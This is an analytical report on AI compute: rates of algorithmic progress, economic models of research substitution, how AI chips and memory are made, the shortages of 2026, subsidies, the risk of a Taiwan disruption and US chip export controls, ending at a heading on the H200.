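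The 22,000× estimate also has a statistical problem. Ho's team assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. In reality, some had better algorithms and data than others, and those with more compute may also have had better methods, which makes the effects of compute and methods hard to separate. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The criticism applies less to Gundlach and colleagues, who trained their own models, but they used the old estimate as the total they were trying to explain.

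Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past algorithms favoured large scale and ask why. They start with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that need more compute because compute was growing and they designed for the larger machines they expected to have. Under a lasting shortage, they would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

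If so, a developer under export controls could achieve more than the historical record suggests. I would not put much weight on that possibility, because a method that saved compute at every scale would have been just as valuable to the largest companies, and years of searching have turned up few methods with large savings.

Progress at a fixed small scale has still been substantial. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. Byrnes attributes 6× of the roughly 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms, 2.5× to more efficient use of the hardware and 8× to better data. The split is a guess. If it is about right, the last three factors together cut the cost of training a model of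 this quality 100-fold in seven years, nearly halving it each year.

### How fast software is improving now

Estimates of current progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues used their scale of model ability to separate the effects of software and compute, drawing on three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation shared a training recipe but differed in size, so their differences in ability showed the effect of compute alone. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to software. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, but estimates from different generations ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

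The price of using a model that reaches a given test score has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* put the factor at about 13. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found factors from 9 to 900, depending on the test and the score.

| Source | Improvement per year | What it covers |
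|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Public recipes and data at 10^19 FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Pre-training algorithms, 2012–2023, as compute grew |
| 2024 analysis led by Ho | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1× to 50×) | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | All training, including reinforcement learning |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5× to 10× | Price of using a model with a given score |
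| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13× | Cost of a given score |

The last two rows cannot be used in place of the others. The price of an answer depends on inference, so it falls when chips get cheaper, providers compete harder or a small model learns to do what only a large one could before. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove the effects of hardware and competition, and estimated the remaining fall in price at about 3× a year. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of that. A company might train a large model, distil it into one a tenth of the size and cut the cost of each answer by about 90%. Customers could then do far more with the same chips, but reaching that level of ability would have taken as much training compute as before.

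The highest estimates for training are hard to believe over long periods. Ho points out that 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Developers' own figures may also count some gains twice. Byrnes imagines a company whose chip utilisation falls from 60% to 40% after it buys more chips, and whose engineers then bring it back to 60%. If the company reports this as a 1.5× software gain and also counts the new chips in full, it has counted the same improvement twice.

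If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years to reach the leader's present level. At 10× a year it needs one year, and at 1.57× it needs five. By then the leader will have more chips and will usually be using the same published methods. To make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, the smaller developer needs software ten times as efficient as the leader's. At 3× a year, that means staying two years ahead in research and keeping the results secret.

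### Can researchers replace experiments?

A developer short of chips might hire more researchers, who could design experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them. Economists describe this choice with a production function, which shows how much research a developer gets from its inputs:

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. The constant γ sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The important number is σ (sigma), the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever input is scarce puts a ceiling on output.

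Suppose γ is one half and the developer begins with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output. The two cases then come apart quickly:

| Change | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 1.98 | 30 |
| A tenth of the compute, same labour | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| A tenth of the compute, 2.8 times the labour | 0.19 | 1.0 |

If σ is 2, the developer can make up for losing 90% of its compute by nearly tripling its number of researchers. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would bring output back to only 20% of its original level.

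Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which describes how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers became more expensive relative to compute in those years. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

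Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run. In that case, the relevant measure is the number of such experiments a company can run, and each one has required more compute as frontier models have grown. When they used this measure instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at about zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

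The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would have little effect if the true ratio were constant, but changes in the true ratio could distort both results. The answer may also depend on researchers' skill, since people who can predict a large model's behaviour from a small one need fewer large experiments.

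AI systems could add to this labour, but running them would use chips that the experiments also need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

The returns to AI labour also seem to diminish quickly. In an experiment by the evaluation group METR, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. Even millions of capable AI researchers might be limited by the need to divide up their work and recombine the results, according to a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

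Cunningham and colleagues ask how productive AI labour would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the process to sustain itself, that 0.065-point gain must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues attribute that entire increase to the 16 points gained since February 2025, which gives about 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure too high, but think the effect of each point is growing.

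Their threshold depends on the disputed rate of software progress. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency has been improving tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same research effort yields about twice as much, and the threshold falls to around 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But they also assume that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale. If those gains do depend on scale, holding training compute constant would make acceleration harder.

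*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can help with research. More capable models can take over more tasks, while more efficient ones do more work per chip. Research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if models improve in both ways. If they only become more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less compute for each. If they only become more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research.

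Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the rate of efficiency gains accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not the compute for experiments or for training new models, so 49% is probably too high if either is a bottleneck.

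## How are AI chips made, and why can so few firms make them?

Better algorithms make up for only part of a chip shortage, so progress still depends on how many chips the industry can produce. Making a chip takes roughly half a year and involves companies in several countries. Typically, an American company designs the chip, a Taiwanese foundry prints its logic dies with Dutch machines, South Korean companies supply most of the memory, and the foundry joins the dies and memory into one package.

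### Design

Engineers describe the circuit in code. Specialised software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, turns the code into a layout of tens of billions of transistors. The layout then goes onto a set of masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

Four American companies lead this step: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 they took more than 90%, by value, of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of its capacity for the packaging that AI chips need.

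Design is the easiest step to enter because it needs no factory. Google had its first AI chip, a fairly simple one, running in its data centres 15 months after starting work. But engineers lay out a chip for one foundry's process, so moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work, which can take a year or more.

### Lithography

The foundry coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects the mask's pattern onto it and etches away the parts that the pattern leaves unprotected. It repeats this for dozens of layers. The narrowest lines it can print in a dense pattern have a width of about

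R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With an NA of 1.35 and a k₁ of 0.3, they print lines 43 nanometres wide. *EUV lithography* uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its NA is only 0.33, but with the same k₁ it prints lines 12 nanometres wide.

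EUV light is hard to produce and harder to steer. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Each mirror absorbs about 30%, so only about 3% (0.7^10) is left after ten mirrors.

The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells these machines, at around $200 million each. It also sells a newer type, High-NA, with an NA of 0.55. TSMC plans to start using High-NA machines in 2030, later than some competitors, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's October earnings call. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the technology would by then be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

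A foundry without EUV can still make narrow lines by splitting one layer's pattern across several DUV exposures, each of which fills gaps left by the one before. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018. But a layer that needs four exposures takes four times as long on the lithography machine, plus extra coating, etching and cleaning. The foundry also has to align each exposure with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, and every pass can introduce more defects.

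Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML's NXT:1980, an older DUV machine, can make 7 nm-class chips, and probably denser ones, if someone ignores or subsidises the poor throughput and yield. Export rules on such machines therefore do more to raise production costs than to prevent production.

### Wafer processing and yield

Between exposures, the foundry deposits thin films, etches them, implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and polishes the surface flat. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. The machines come mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

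TSMC had 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These shares cover all chips, including simple ones made on old nodes, so they understate TSMC's position in AI, where it makes the logic dies for all four leading designers.

Other companies can reach the same nodes. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, as TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes. Making large chips in large numbers with few defects is harder. The simplest formula for *yield*, the share of chips that work, is

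Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. It assumes that defects fall at random and that one is enough to ruin a die.

Huawei's 910C chip has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and its successor, the 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller mainly to improve yield, because TSMC had made many of the earlier ones and the newer ones would depend much more on SMIC. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure:

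665 mm²: Y = e^(−6.65 × 0.2) = 26%

400 mm²: Y = e^(−4.00 × 0.2) = 45%

A standard wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies, of which about 21 work, or about 143 of the smaller ones, of which about 64 work. That is enough for 10 chips of the old design or 32 of the new one. Each new chip contains less silicon, but the total area of working silicon per wafer rises by about 80%.

If repeated exposures raised the defect density from 0.2 to 0.3, the yields would fall to 14% and 30%. The effect of defects on a small phone processor is much milder:

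| Defects per cm² | 100 mm² (phone processor) | 400 mm² | 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 82% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 4% |

Real yields are usually better than the formula predicts because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but the company sells it with 132 switched on, so a die with a few faulty blocks is still usable.

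The table also helps explain why foundries usually start a new node with phone chips. A foundry can sell small dies profitably while its defect density is still high, and it learns from each batch how to reduce defects. Patel and colleagues found the same incentive at SMIC, which in 2025 gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips because mobile processors made better business sense.

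### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack consists of eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, joined by thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, a stack of eight works 92% of the time and a stack of twelve 89%. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), HBM also uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising to nearly four with the newest generation, HBM4.

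Only three companies make HBM in large quantities. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is an American company that makes much of its memory in Asia.

The order can change quickly. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that SK Hynix then had trouble with signals in its HBM4, which delayed customers' approval and pushed volume production back to the third quarter. The investment firm Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue that quarter, by $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion. A company that has never made HBM should expect a long wait for its first large customer, since even the most experienced maker can lose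 its lead over one new generation.

### Packaging and testing

A lithography machine can expose only about 850 mm² at a time, which limits the size of a single die. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia's dies had grown close to that limit, and that the company moved to chips with more than one die with its Blackwell generation.

TSMC uses a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) to mount the logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring that connects them. Blackwell has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was making packages five times the size of the exposure limit and developing versions nine and fourteen times the limit.

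Failures cost more in bigger packages. By the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of what the four designers spent on chip components, packaging 15% and logic dies 13–14%, according to Epoch AI. A bad connection can therefore waste memory worth several times as much as the logic beside it.

TSMC does most of this packaging in Taiwan, but the Taiwanese company ASE and the American company Amkor offer similar packaging. Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's competing method, EMIB, for some of their chips.

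Before packaging, fine probes test each die on the wafer so that the packaging plant can discard the bad ones. A longer test then runs the packaged chip at full speed and temperature. Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States make most of the test machines, and Taiwanese contractors do much of the testing.

### The bottleneck in 2026

Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then added capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tightest constraint during 2025. Advanced logic was less of a constraint that year because the four designers used only about a tenth of it and could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs.

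Outbidding other buyers has since become harder. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main chips to TSMC's 3 nm node. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI chips would take just under 60% of the node's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If TSMC switched a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, equal to about 12% of the 5.9 million AI chips Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce that year.

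TSMC can't add wafers quickly because its clean rooms are full. It normally stops expanding a node once it reaches its planned capacity, but it has made an exception for 3 nm and is also converting 5 nm equipment. The first of its new 3 nm plants, in Tainan in southern Taiwan, is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027.

TSMC was also slow to respond to the AI boom, which began in late 2022. Its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. A foundry that overestimates demand is left with expensive empty plants, and TSMC now sends staff to check construction progress at American data centres.

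Extra logic dies are useless without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which was also in short supply in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

The boom in ordinary DRAM made things worse. DRAM revenue in the second quarter was nearly five times that of a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. It rose another 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion, as cloud companies ordered more server memory, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Samsung earned $72.8 billion of that, so if Bernstein is right, HBM brought in only about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue. Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM or more so, so memory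 makers had little reason to move wafers to HBM unless AI companies paid more for it.

Packaging was still in short supply, though less so. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection that the gap between CoWoS demand and supply would narrow from about 20% to 10% over 2026. In September, Chen (2026) still listed packaging among the shortages in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Memory and 3 nm logic were probably the two binding limits on chip output in 2026, and easing only one would have added few chips.

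TSMC largely decides who gets the logic wafers. In 2026 it gave AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics, because AI chips sell for more and account for most of its growth. Nvidia and Apple held most of its advanced capacity, according to Chen, while Amazon's share at 3 nm was growing. Makers of cheaper phones had to keep selling old models for longer, move to the 2 nm node or go without.

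Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Chipmaking equipment may become the next constraint. TSMC described equipment supply as tight, and the analyst Dylan Patel thinks there will soon be too few EUV machines, according to a forum post on SemiWiki (2026).

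### How long a newcomer would need

The times below are rough estimates, based on how long other companies took.

| Step | Leading firms | Time for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (US) | 2–3 years |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 15 years or more |
| Advanced wafer processing | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 10 years, or 4–5 for an experienced foundry in a new country |
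| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | About 10 years, or 2–4 for an existing DRAM maker |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 2–4 years |
| Testing | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | 1–2 years, using their machines |

ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers only began using EUV for volume production in 2019. The Chinese memory company CXMT started in 2016 and was still making very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the beginning of 2026, despite generous state support.

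Money is the other barrier. TSMC planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, which it can afford because it keeps about 66% of its revenue after production costs. A newcomer would have to spend on a similar scale while earning much less from each wafer, because more of its chips would be defective. If it had 0.5 defects per square centimetre and an established foundry had 0.1, 14% of its 400 mm² dies would work, compared with 67% of the foundry's. Each working die would then cost the newcomer five times as much, even if its wafers cost the same to make.

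Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chipmaking project, Terafab, and are negotiating with TSMC about working together. Wei said that several arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to run the plant.

### What subsidies have bought

Governments have tried to speed up plant construction outside Taiwan, mostly by paying established companies to build there. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing grants, less than TSMC now invests in a year, and added a 25% tax credit that Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The table lists the main projects that could matter for advanced chips.

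| Project | Public money | Production | Most advanced node |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $6.6 billion grant, plus tax credits | One plant since late 2024 | 4 nm; 3 nm due in 2027 |
| Intel, mainly US | $11.1 billion, including $8.9 billion for a stake | Several plants | 2 nm class |
| Rapidus, Japan | About ¥1.7 trillion ($12 billion) committed by 2025 | Pilot line since 2025; volume production planned for 2027 | 2 nm prototypes |
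| TSMC and partners, Japan | Up to ¥1.2 trillion ($8 billion) | One plant since late 2024 | 12 nm; 3 nm due in 2028 |
| TSMC and partners, Germany | €5 billion | Planned for 2027 | 12 nm |

TSMC's Arizona site has made the most progress. According to the City of Phoenix, the first plant's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, which addresses the common worry that American workers couldn't match Taiwanese quality. The second plant should start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027. TrendForce (2025) reports that Arizona should have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below when the six plants planned by 2025 are finished.

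For AI, the results so far are modest. The Arizona plant can make 4 nm logic dies for Blackwell, but not the 3 nm dies that the newest AI chips need. TrendForce reported that early batches went to Taiwan for packaging, and that in January 2026 TSMC was still seeking permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona. With most of the memory coming from South Korea, the United States makes almost no advanced AI chips from start to finish.

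It's also hard to say how much of the investment the subsidies caused. TSMC has raised its planned spending in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. When it won its grant in 2024, it planned to spend $65 billion, so the grant covered about a tenth of the cost. The original tax credit could have been worth another $16 billion if all $65 billion qualified.

The plan has quadrupled since then with no new grant, while AI demand rose sharply and the US government threatened tariffs on imported chips. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that Wei gave no firm timetable for the latest $100 billion and said the pace would depend mostly on the market and customers' demand. Subsidies probably helped get the first plants built, and customers are now paying for most of the expansion.

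Production there also costs more than in Taiwan. TSMC expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the following years. At its quarterly revenue of $46.7 billion, each point equals about $470 million in gross profit a quarter.

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, paying with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to the company but not yet handed over. The deal gave Intel political backing but little new money. Intel has a 2 nm-class process running in Arizona, which makes it the only American-owned company close to TSMC's level, but it has used the process mainly for its own PC and server processors. If Intel wins large orders for AI chips, the stake will look like a cheap way to have preserved a second supplier.

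Japan has backed both an established company, TSMC, and a newcomer, Rapidus. TSMC's first Japanese plant opened quickly but makes older kinds of chip. Rapidus, founded in 2022, licensed technology from IBM and is trying to start at 2 nm. It reported its first working 2 nm transistors in 2025, but making large dies with a good yield is much harder, and Rapidus has no older node to learn on.

The European Union has made the least progress. Its Chips Act of 2023 aimed to mobilise €43 billion and raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025, the European Court of Auditors cited a forecast of 11.7%. That year Intel cancelled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg for which Germany had promised about €10 billion. The Dresden plant in the table will mainly serve car makers and other industry, and its nodes are too old to make competitive AI chips. Europe's strongest AI hardware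 company is still ASML, which gained its lead long before the Act.

### If production in Taiwan stopped

TSMC plans to build 13 more advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and only five or six abroad. TSMC usually loses days of output when an earthquake hits the island. A blockade could stop production for much longer, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy, and a war could destroy the plants.

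Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Chip technology has since advanced and plants have become more expensive, so replacing the foundries would now cost more.

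The world's stock of AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a year without new supply would leave it at about 30% of the size it would otherwise have reached. Epoch AI expected Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all chipmakers combined had sold by the end of 2025.

Some production would continue. The Arizona plant could keep making 4 nm dies as long as it had supplies and spare parts, and Amkor or Intel could package some of them. South Korea could still supply HBM, unless the conflict cut off its shipping too. Samsung and Intel could take over some designs, but only after a year or more of redesign and with far less capacity. These sources might supply a small fraction of the lost output in the first year.

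Chips already in data centres would keep running, so AI services wouldn't stop. The largest developers could keep increasing the size of their training runs for a while by reassigning chips that serve users or run experiments. Companies that own their chips would be best placed, and those that rent would face much higher prices when their contracts ended.

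## How do export controls restrict access to AI chips?

Almost every AI chip depends at some stage on American designs, software or machines. The United States uses that dependence to control where the chips go, even when they are shipped from a Taiwanese factory to another Asian country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides who gets a licence.

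### How a licence requirement works

If a company in Beijing orders Nvidia chips from Taiwan, the seller first has to establish whether American export law applies. The law always applies to goods shipped from the United States. For goods from elsewhere, BIS relies on the *foreign direct product rule*. This rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. In practice, the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. In 2020, the US government used it to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

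The seller then matches the product to an entry on a control list. AI chips fall under entry 3A090 if they meet its performance criteria.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination and buyer. BIS sorts countries into groups, and group D:5 contains more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A controlled AI chip needs a licence to go to any of them or to Macau. It also needs one if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, wherever the buyer operates. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore counts as a Chinese buyer. BIS confirmed this reading in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A separate register, the Entity List, names individual companies such as Huawei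 that need licences for a much wider range of goods.

Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on its review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses the application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application separately. A government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

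### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's power by its *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

If a chip can work at several precisions, the one that gives the highest result sets its score. The H100 does 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits:

989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the speed doubles but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same.

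The main threshold is 4,800. On its own it would have an obvious gap. A quarter of an H100, sold as a separate chip, would have a TPP of only 3,956, and a buyer could connect four of them. So BIS added a second test:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in mm²

The H100's die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. A chip with a quarter of the H100's TPP and a quarter of its area would have the same density. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower category covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

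| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | about 22 | 8.0 TB/s |

The H100 and H200 have the same logic die and differ only in memory, so both are at more than three times the main threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 for China. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold and its performance density is 9% below the 3.2 threshold, so it stayed out of both categories.

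TPP measures arithmetic speed but not memory speed. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. For a model with 50 gigabytes of parameters, memory speed limits a single conversation to 80 tokens a second on an H20 and 67 on an H100. The H20 is poor for training but good for generating long answers, which became more valuable once reasoning models arrived.

### How the chip rules changed

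The first rule came out on 7 October 2022. BIS said it was meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, because of their military uses. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, needed one because it scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

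Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in October with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the test for link speed, which had been too easy to design around, and introduced one for performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, and Nvidia brought out the H20.

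In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI chip exports worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, divided countries into tiers. About 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, embargoed countries could buy almost none, and most others each had a default allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027. That allowance equals about 50,000 H100s, half the number in the first Colossus cluster. The rule also covered the weights of some closed AI models.

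Industry and allied governments protested against the diffusion rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The formal repeal took another 18 months. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because the rule had also written some older guidance into law.

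Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed an export licence, because of the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

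### Memory and machines

Controls on finished chips would have little lasting effect if China could make equally good ones. The October 2022 rule therefore also restricted chipmaking machines for Chinese plants that made advanced logic or memory chips, and barred Americans from helping those plants without a licence. But companies outside the United States also make these machines, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. If only American companies had stopped selling, foreign competitors could have taken their customers.

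The Netherlands had never licensed the export of an EUV machine to China. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. A year later it added two older models, including the NXT:1980, which is good enough to make 7 nm-class chips. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including equipment for cleaning, deposition and etching. Japan's rule doesn't mention China, but China isn't among the roughly 40 friendly countries exempt from the strictest procedure.

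The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment have gaps. They started later than the American ones, which gave Chinese plants time to stock up, and machines ASML had already delivered stayed in use. The Dutch and Japanese governments also have less reason than the American government to accept lost sales, because chipmaking equipment is a much larger part of their technology exports.

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering HBM, machines and software. The controls apply to memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack supplies about 7, so they cover every stack that a competitive AI chip would use. HBM was a good target because Chinese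 firms could already produce some logic dies at SMIC but hardly any HBM.

The same rule extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment and to HBM from South Korea. BIS exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. It also exempted memory already mounted on a finished AI chip, because whether that memory can be exported depends on the chip's classification. Nvidia could therefore sell China the H20, with 96 gigabytes of HBM, until April 2025, even though Samsung could not sell Huawei the memory separately.

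### Did Nvidia sell the H200?

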